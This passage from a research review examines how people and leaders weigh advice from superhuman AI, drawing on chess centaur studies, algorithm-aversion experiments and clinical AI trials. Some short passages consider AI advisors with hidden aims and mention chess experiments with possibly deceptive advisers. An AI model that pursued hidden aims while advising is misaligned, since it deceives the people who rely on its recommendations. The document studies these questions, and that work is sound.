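*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal publication 2025), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, tested how far this conversion can go. The study used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns, which they called concepts, that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

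Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set. Because the study had only four participants and no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The results do suggest that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts if they are among the best in the world and have time to study, advantages that a prime minister with only thirty-six hours would lack.

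### Human and engine teams in chess

Chess players have also worked with engines during games. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that few examined collaboration between people and AI. They also warn against confusing two results: a person playing better with an engine's help than without it, and the pair playing better than either would alone. Only the second shows that the human is adding something, because a person can improve with help while the pair still plays no better than the engine alone.

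In "freestyle" chess tournaments, players could use any engines they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that between 2005 and 2008 these human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best humans and the best machines playing alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 event with ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Much of their skill lay in deciding which lines the computers should examine more deeply.

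Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues compared conventional, centaur and engine-only chess tournaments and found that the abilities people needed to work with engines were unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional playing ability. Çelikok, an AI researcher quoted in FCAI's *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, says that novices have done best in centaur (human-engine) teams because they lack strong opinions, whereas grandmasters think they know better and override the machine. This is an interview remark, not a measurement, but it is consistent with Krakowski's result.

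Human overrides of engine moves stopped improving play at some point in the 2010s, though no study has established exactly when. This could have happened even if players remained just as good at spotting an engine's errors. Suppose a grandmaster notices half of the engine's mistakes but also wrongly rejects 5% of its good moves, and that a correct override gains as much as a mistaken one loses. The grandmaster's overrides then help on balance only if more than one in eleven of the engine's moves is a mistake, so they stop helping once the engine improves past that point.

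| Engine's error rate | Mistakes corrected per 100 moves | Good moves rejected per 100 moves | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.95 | −4.45 |

When a player overrules an engine, the same judgement that slightly improves a fallible engine's play makes a very good engine's play much worse. A player whose overrides used to work has no obvious sign that they have stopped working, and may remember the successes.

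Partnerships between players and engines survive mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. Its international federation allows engines, and most games between leading players now end in draws. Players still choose which lines to analyse for longer, pick between moves that the engine rates as equal, and steer towards the few kinds of position that engines misjudge. They contribute more by directing the engine's analysis than by rejecting its conclusions.

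*Modeling the Centaur* suggests that knowing when to trust a partner may not require expertise. Its experiment paired Maia, a program that imitates human play, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. A third program, the "manager", chose between their moves. A manager with chess expertise, which evaluated the moves themselves, achieved only a small part of the possible gain from combining the two. A manager without that expertise did better by learning from results. Its internal workings gave the recommended moves no more attention than other legal moves, so it seems to have learned which partner to rely on in which kind of position. It had a vast supply of games to learn from, which a leader learning when to trust an advisor may not have.

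### Advice during a game

Experienced players do not always accept better advice. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate chess positions by choosing from four answers. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. The stronger adviser, a human player rated higher than any participant, was right 75% of the time.

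| Players | Right before advice | Right after the stronger adviser's advice | Right if they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.8% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Lower-rated half | 31.2% | 42.5% | 75% |

Both groups gained only about a quarter of this adviser's advantage. The averages include players who knew only that the advice was equally likely to come from the strong adviser or a weak one, so they had some reason for caution. But even players who knew the advice came from the strong adviser kept their own answer about half the time when the advice differed from it. Players could earn $10 for a correct answer, and the positions were a familiar kind of exercise, so indifference and ignorance of the task are not good explanations. Players who said they liked to be in control were more likely to keep their answers.

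Engines may get a better reception because every chess player knows their record. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested their help in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 working paper that they summarise in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it flagged such moments without showing the move (an attention signal). In the rest, they had no help.

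Players did better with either type of signal than with no help. They made the best immediate moves with action signals, but made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. Attention signals helped less at the critical moment, but they made players think harder and improved their later moves. They gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals.

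The 70% figure looks encouraging for a distrusted advisor. The advisor could tell a leader which of the week's decisions mattered most, and the leader could benefit without accepting any strange recommendation. This works only if the leader can find the right answer by thinking harder. A warning that move 37 was critical would have made a professional think for longer, but it probably would not have led them to a move that people play once in 10,000 times.

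The uncharted waters effect is more troubling for a leader who follows opaque advice once and then goes back to deciding alone. After withdrawing the brigades, the prime minister would have to manage a situation that only the advisor had foreseen. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) explores engines that recommend moves their human partners can follow up well, even if a stronger player would choose differently.

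Easy access to answers may also leave people less able to judge them. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess-club students, who all received automatic alerts at critical positions. One group could also press a button to reveal the best move. That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who had only the alerts. Its members asked for more help as the weeks went on, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much.

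In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave Diplomacy players advice from CICERO, an AI that plays the game. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and break them. In a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them, and reading it could be an advantage even to players who rejected it. The formula for the realised edge counts rejected advice as worth nothing, so it may slightly understate what a sceptical leader gains, though a dozen games is too few to say by how much.

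### Which of these conditions hold outside games

Several features of Go and chess made it easy for players to accept the engines. Results came quickly, players could test the engines many times, everyone agreed on the score, losing did little harm, and the engines were built only to win. Few important decisions in government or business have all of these features.

| Condition | Go and chess | War | Currency crisis | Merger |
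|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast results | Within hours | Days for a battle, years for a war | Hours for the exchange rate, years for the economy | Days for the share price, years for profits |
| Many repetitions | Yes | Only for small engagements | No | Only for firms that buy often |
| Agreed score | Yes | Rarely | In part | In part |
| Cheap losses | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| No hidden aims in the advisor | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

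Repetition matters partly because it lets players test a disputed move. Suppose a strange move wins 55% of games and the conventional one wins 50%. About 1,600 games with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and a computer can play them at no risk to anyone. The rules determine who won each game, so players don't have to rely on the engine's evaluation of the move.

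Fast results are of limited use when people have not agreed how to judge them. On 16 September 1992 the British government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% to defend the pound, announced a further rise to 15%, and then withdrew the pound from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism that evening. The result came within a day, but the economy recovered afterwards, and many economists came to regard the exit as a benefit. If an advisor had recommended leaving a month earlier, ministers would have seen it as advice to accept a humiliation, and observers could still argue about whether the advice was right.

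The results of a merger are clearer, but they take years to appear. Daimler merged with the American carmaker Chrysler in 1998, in a deal worth about $36 billion, and sold 80% of Chrysler for $7.4 billion nine years later. If the directors had followed advice to stay out, they would never have seen that loss, and might have gone on believing that the advisor had made them miss a great opportunity. A company that buys dozens of small firms a year can judge its advisor more easily, because it can compare the purchases the advisor favoured with the others.

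Some decisions in war resemble games. An air-defence unit may fire at hundreds of drones in a month and know within minutes whether it hit them, so its officers could learn to trust a machine's odd-looking instructions much as Go players did. A government deciding whether to abandon a frontier gets no such practice. An army could therefore come to follow its advisor closely on decisions that each matter little, while its government still hesitated to follow it on the most important decision.

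Game engines had no hidden aims, which was easy to overlook because nobody had reason to suspect otherwise. AlphaGo, Lee's opponent, was trained only to win, and professionals who study with an engine can assume that it isn't designed to make them lose. Miller and colleagues proposed their chess experiments with possibly deceptive advisers to see what happens when players can't make that assumption.

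## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Go and chess players accepted superhuman engines after years of watching them win, but a leader with a new advisor has no such history. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how people treat advice from machines they know little about, and found two opposite tendencies. Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than on a human, or on oneself, when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person.

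### How psychologists measure advice-taking

Most experiments on advice follow the same steps. A participant makes a first estimate of some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Some researchers pay participants for accuracy. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the participant moves:

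weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an intelligence analyst thinks the troops on the border have 40 days of supplies. The advisor says 20 days, and the analyst revises the estimate to 34. The weight of advice is (34 − 40)/(20 − 40) = 0.3, on a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it fully.

If a person's own estimate and the adviser's are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it less. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), because people favour their own opinion over someone else's. The quality of the adviser still mattered in their experiments, where the average weight was 0.26 for participants with a poor adviser and 0.52 for those with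 a good one, as reported by Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022).

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference.

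Psychologists have several explanations for egocentric discounting. People may stay too close to their first estimate, or be overconfident. They also know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, so discounting should be worse when advice is opaque. But missing information is not the whole cause. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every trial and, in one experiment, an explicit description of their own and the adviser's abilities. They still favoured their own judgement, and on average missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

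A weight of 0.5 is far too low for a superhuman advisor. Suppose the leader's estimates typically miss by 30 and the advisor's by 10, and their errors are independent and unbiased. The best weight on the advisor's estimate is then 30²/(30² + 10²) = 0.9. At any weight w, the typical error of the final estimate is √[((1 − w) × 30)² + (w × 10)²].

| Weight of advice | Typical error | Share of the advisor's advantage gained |
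|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 0% |
| 0.32 | 20.6 | 47% |
| 0.37 | 19.3 | 54% |
| 0.48 | 16.3 | 68% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100% |

Someone who moves only 37% of the way toward the advice still gets more than half the benefit. But this works only for quantities that people can average. The prime minister must either withdraw the brigades or leave them in place, and a compromise might be worse than both.

Averages also hide differences between people. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that people often either keep their own estimate or adopt the adviser's. A mean weight of 0.37 could come from a group in which 37% of people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it, and if the decision is yes or no, those who ignore it gain nothing.

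### How the debate began

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. In several of their experiments, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to those of a more accurate statistical model. In one experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts and the results. Many rejected the model even after seeing it outperform them. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they seemed to forgive less easily than their own.

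If leaders react in the same way, they may soon lose confidence in an advisor that is still much better than the cabinet. An advisor that fails on 5% of its recommendations has a 79% chance of at least one failure in its first thirty, and one that fails on 1% has a 26% chance.

The same three researchers reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and knew that the model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. Slightly under half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about 70% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 2, 5 or 10 points. The size of the limit made little difference. An advisor might similarly let the prime minister choose the hour of the broadcast and the wording of the speech. But the experiment does not show whether a little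 control would win over someone who objects to the central recommendation.

Other remedies have had modest effects. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. They suggest, for example, telling users how many other people had found the algorithm useful. This would be hard to do for a head of government whose advisor has no other users.

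Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, forecast songs' chart rankings and predicted romantic attraction. Everyone doing a task received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. In the photograph task, the average weight of advice was about 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people.

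The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people who had seen a model err to choose between it and their own judgment. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and their participants had not seen it fail. When participants could choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, most still chose the algorithm's, but the majority was smaller than when the alternative was a stranger's estimate. A leader's decision is closer to Dietvorst's set-up, since the usual alternative to the advice is what the leader already wanted to do.

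Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals, who are closer to a prime minister's staff than the usual participants. Pálfi and colleagues report that these experts gave algorithmic advice a weight of only 0.15 to 0.30, even on tasks outside their field, such as business forecasting. They also discounted advice from people, so they were not averse to algorithms in particular. Their caution made them less accurate than lay people who listened to the same advice.

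### What the meta-analyses found

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, uses 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when people prefer AI to humans. It measures this preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). If one person rated the human and another rated the AI, a d of −0.50 would mean that the human got the higher rating about 64% of the time.

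People may be averse to AI even when they think it is more capable. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates results by whether people thought AI was more capable and whether they wanted personal treatment. With a few outlying results removed, the average was −0.43 (negative values indicate aversion) when people thought AI was more capable but wanted personal treatment, nearly as low as when they thought it less capable. Even when people thought AI was more capable and didn't want personal treatment, the researchers expected most new studies to find values between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find mild aversion. A prime minister may well think that a border crisis is unlike any other and needs individual treatment, even while accepting that the advisor knows more than the general staff.

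Zehnle and colleagues, in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, consumers were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). Their responses were less favorable in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion weakened over time, especially when people were judging the AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may have produced some of it.

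These averages measure something different from the weight of advice. A patient may prefer a human doctor and still change an estimate by 45% after receiving an algorithm's advice. The meta-analyses also mix ratings of AI with choices about whether to use it. The newest articles in the *Psychological Bulletin* analysis date from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so most participants had never used a system that could discuss its advice with them.

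In the *Psychological Bulletin* analysis, appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. This is probably because people who act on advice have to live with the result. In a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who only had to evaluate advice rated AI and human advice about equally, but those who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice. The preference was weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally. Officials who rate an AI advisor's proposals highly in a review may therefore still hesitate to carry them out.

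Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments since 2020 and argues that neither aversion nor appreciation describes people in general. He argues that it is more useful to ask whether people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies, which he calls calibrated reliance.

### Advice that is far from one's own view

The most valuable advice in the erosion argument is far from what the leader already thinks. Early studies reviewed by Pálfi and colleagues found that people give advice less weight as this distance grows. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think people dismiss extreme opinions, so very distant advice moves them less than moderately distant advice. Others, including Thomas Schultze and colleagues, think more distant advice still moves people further, but each extra step of distance adds less.

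Both accounts predict that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate, but they differ on how far people move. Suppose advice 10 points away moves someone by 4 points, a weight of 0.40. If the shift grows with the square root of the distance, advice 90 points away moves the same person by 12 points, a weight of 0.13. Someone who dismisses extreme opinions might move by 3 points, or not at all, so an advisor would influence that person more by recommending something less surprising.

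When a decision is yes or no, people who give all advice the same weight are still less likely to act on surprising advice. Suppose the prime minister will act on a proposal once 60% confident that it is right, and the adviser is 95% confident in both a new tariff and the withdrawal of the brigades. The prime minister starts at 50% for the tariff and 10% for the withdrawal. If the prime minister gives the advice a weight of 0.37, confidence in the tariff rises to 67%, enough to approve it, but confidence in the withdrawal rises only to 41%. Agreeing to the withdrawal would require a weight of 0.59, which is more than people in these experiments usually give even to advisers who sound expert.

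A leader can have good reason to doubt advice that is far from their own judgment. If an advisor's errors are always modest, a large disagreement is mostly due to the leader's own error, and it is still best to give the advice a lot of weight, however surprising it is. But if the advisor is usually excellent and occasionally produces nonsense, a large share of the nonsense will be among the advice furthest from the leader's judgment. AlphaGo's blunders after Lee Sedol's move 78 were errors of this kind. A leader who discounts extreme advice may be guarding against a real danger, but will also discount some of the best recommendations.

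People do not always rely less on advice that is further from their own estimate. Pálfi and colleagues gave family doctors descriptions of hypothetical patients and estimates from an established cancer-risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator's estimate and their own about equal weight, and their reliance on the calculator did not fall much when the two disagreed.

Timing also affects how much people rely on algorithmic advice. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants discuss a prize and then secretly choose to split it or steal it. Nearly all of them promise to split, but 46% steal. Participants watched 20 clips and predicted what the contestants would do. They saw flags on four clips for which an algorithm, more accurate than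 they were, had made high-confidence predictions. Participants relied on the flags much more when they saw them before the clip than after it, and only the early flags made them significantly more accurate. Those who saw the flags late became more confident in their own ability, although they had the same information as those who saw them early.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies. The algorithm's advice influenced people in all nine studies where it came first, but had little or no effect in the four where it came later. The comparison is rough, because some of the late advice went to judges and restaurant inspectors, who might have resisted it at any time. But the standard experiment always asks people for their own estimate before giving them advice, so it may exaggerate how much they discount advice they ask for at the start. A prime minister who consults the advisor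 before the cabinet has met may be much easier to persuade than one who has already heard the generals' case.

### Following advice that is wrong

Experiments have found that people often rely on bad advice from chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, the phenomenon Mazarr cites. They distinguish this uncritical acceptance from deliberately giving a tool a limited task, as people do with a calculator.

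Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

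| First experiment (359 people) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, although half of its answers were false.

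The 80% figure exaggerates how many people the chatbot misled, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that comes most easily to mind, and more than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were also wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, it still lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, a large drop.

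The correct answers are more relevant to a superhuman advisor because they were the counterintuitive ones. Participants accepted them almost every time they asked, but could check them, since anyone who hears that the ball costs 5 cents can add up the prices. The experiment shows that people readily follow surprising advice they can verify, and that many do not verify an answer that already seems right.

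In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. Payment and feedback thus made them better at telling good advice from bad, without making them more suspicious in general. They were still much less accurate when the chatbot was wrong (46%) than when they answered without it (64%). In a separate experiment, a 30-second limit on each question lowered accuracy, but participants who consulted the chatbot were no more likely to follow its wrong answers.

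AI advice also discourages people from admitting ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have a reason to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). A cabinet that would have asked for more time might therefore decide at once.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. On the first four, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

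In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence about the fifth question. Among those who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% adopted the assistant's answer when the assistant had always been right, and 61% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the assistant's record made almost no difference. Participants trusted the assistant from the start and trusted it less only when they learned of its mistakes, whereas a distrustful leader would need to build trust slowly.

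In a survey, participants who received no feedback reported that the assistant that was always wrong had made more errors than the one that was always right, yet they followed both equally often. Attitudes and behaviour can therefore differ in either direction. People may approve of AI but prefer a human when they have to act, or suspect an AI is wrong but still follow it because they have no better answer of their own.

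The third experiment is the closest to a leader's problem. Its final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer.

| Participants who switched to the wrong answer | Conversation | One-line message |
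|---|---|---|
| Feedback, assistant always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, assistant always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, assistant always right before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, assistant always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

After only four successes, the assistant persuaded two-thirds of participants to give up a belief they had been almost sure of. This is strong evidence that people sometimes accept advice that contradicts a firm belief. But when the assistant had the same record and gave no reasons, it persuaded only a quarter. If leaders behave the same way, the forty pages that accompany the recommendation to withdraw the brigades may greatly affect whether they follow it.

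Giving reasons can also persuade people of false claims. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that participants who were unsure of their answer were about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth. Confident participants did somewhat better. Among participants who were 90% confident, the AI persuaded about 77% of those who had been wrong and 60% of those who had been right. Refusal was therefore less than twice as common when the advice was bad (40%) as when it was good (23%). The leader in the earlier calculation needed a warning sign that was more than eight times as common when the advisor was wrong as when it was right.

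In the fourth experiment, AI assistants persuaded people in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. A perfect record increased the AI's persuasiveness much more than the humans'. The AI systems were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both well behind the best current models, so a superhuman adviser would probably be even more persuasive.

### How far the findings apply to leaders

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, who received a few dollars or course credit for answering questions that meant little to them. The advice was rarely both superhuman and shocking. In most weight-of-advice studies it came from another participant or a simple model, and the chatbots in the more recent experiments argued about puzzles with known answers. No participant faced stakes like those of a war. Experiments with military cadets and executives come closer, but still fall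 well short of a real crisis.

Leaders face several conditions at once that these experiments mostly studied separately. They usually have firm opinions, which make people harder to persuade. They often hear advice after their staff have told them what to think, which reduces the advice's influence. They also face high stakes but get little of the feedback that accompanied the payments in Shaw and Nave's experiment, so it is unclear whether the stakes alone would make them more discerning.

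Experience may also make confident people less receptive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. The advice was always sound, but participants never learned whether it had been. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on, apparently because comparing it with their own judgement was tiring. The decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some of the decisions and said it was being selective. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less advice from the selective AI.

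A self-assured prime minister may therefore have become less willing to listen to an advisor that has made three hundred recommendations in four years, even if nearly all of them were good. The advisor might do better to give no advice on fishing quotas, so that the prime minister is more likely to listen to its advice on the brigades. But the prime minister would then have a shorter record of its advice, and so less evidence for trusting it, when the crisis came.

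The experiments support the premise that leaders discount opaque advice mainly on subjects where they already have firm views. On unfamiliar subjects, such as the design of a financial rescue, the same leaders may readily accept a fluent explanation. The prime minister could then reject good advice about the army, which every general has an opinion on, but approve a disastrous plan for the banks because nobody in the room felt able to object.

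## Experts who override a better machine

Doctors, judges and hiring managers resemble a prime minister more closely than most participants in advice experiments do. They know their field, have to answer for their decisions and are free to override a machine, replacing its recommendation with another choice. Researchers can estimate what would have happened if the machine had decided the overridden cases alone, but nobody can do that for the withdrawal of two brigades.

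### When an override helps

If a question has two possible answers, an override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. The human therefore improves on the machine only if the machine is wrong in more than half the cases the human overrides.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans for a disease and gets 900 right. A doctor who would get 750 right without help sees the AI's answers and overrides 120 of them. Of these overrides, 40 correct an error and 80 replace a right answer with a wrong one. Together they get 900 + 40 − 80 = 860 scans right, or 86%, which is better than the doctor's 75% but worse than the AI's 90%.

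The doctor overrides 40% of the AI's wrong answers and only 9% of its right ones. But the AI, like a strong chess engine, is right so much more often than it is wrong that most of the overrides are still mistakes. The hospital may never notice, because it will see accuracy rise from 75% to 86% after it buys the AI. It would have to score the AI's answers separately to learn that the overrides led to 40 fewer correct diagnoses.

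With more than two possible answers, the condition is stricter, because a doctor may replace one wrong answer with another. The threshold of one half also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should override the AI's all-clear whenever the chance that the patient is ill exceeds one in three. Likewise, a prime minister can be right to override an advisor that is probably correct when bad advice could ruin the country. This will be scored as an error in studies that measure only accuracy.

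### Doctors with AI advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose first results circulated in 2023. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions or both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the AI alone, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with AI against the average judgement of five experienced specialists.

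The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own assessments moved closer to them, reducing the average gap by 18%, but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. Only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust does not explain these results.

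Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how the doctors were randomly assigned to use conventional resources either alone or with the chatbot GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, and graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

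Many of the doctors may never have received good advice, so this result does not show that they rejected it. They had to decide what to ask, and Goh and colleagues thought that inexperience with chatbots might explain the poor result. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomised trial, tried to address this with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. A prime minister whose advisor volunteers its recommendations would receive them without having to decide what to ask.

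Doctors gained more from GPT-4 when deciding how to treat patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 doctors to answer open-ended questions about five written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. The trial also tested GPT-4 alone, which scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

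Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of overrides, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported its answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors gained about 71% of what they would have gained by always adopting its answer.

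In 219 cases, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these, but the doctors still ended with a wrong answer in 61 of them. The doctors were right in the other 48 and kept their answer in 31. So when the doctors held out against CORA and one side was right, CORA was wrong only about a third of the time. In six other cases, the doctor's first answer and CORA's were both right, but the doctor switched to a wrong one.

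The sources greatly affected whether the doctors accepted CORA's answer.

| | Adopted CORA's answer when only CORA was right | Kept own answer when only the doctor was right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thought a source supported CORA | 77% | 35% |
| Doctor thought no source supported CORA | 34% | 92% |

In cases where the doctor saw no support for CORA's answer and only one of them was right, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times, so the doctors would have done better to follow CORA even without support. These cases are the nearest thing in these trials to opaque advice, and the doctors followed it about a third of the time when it was right and they were wrong. Some of them may have judged the sources unhelpful because they already disbelieved the answer, so the table does not prove that missing support caused the refusals.

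Unlike these experiments, the trials Sánchez describes affected patients' treatment. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when an AI flagged suspicious spots on the screen, and in 40.4% without it.

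These trials compared doctors with and without AI but had no group in which the AI decided alone, so they cannot show whether doctors lost some of the AI's advantage by overriding it. The advice was also easy to check. When the AI flags a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look again and remove the growth, but the general staff cannot check the neighbour's intentions this way.

### When people and AI do better together

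*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (both figures are Hedges' g).

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g |
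|---|---|
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |

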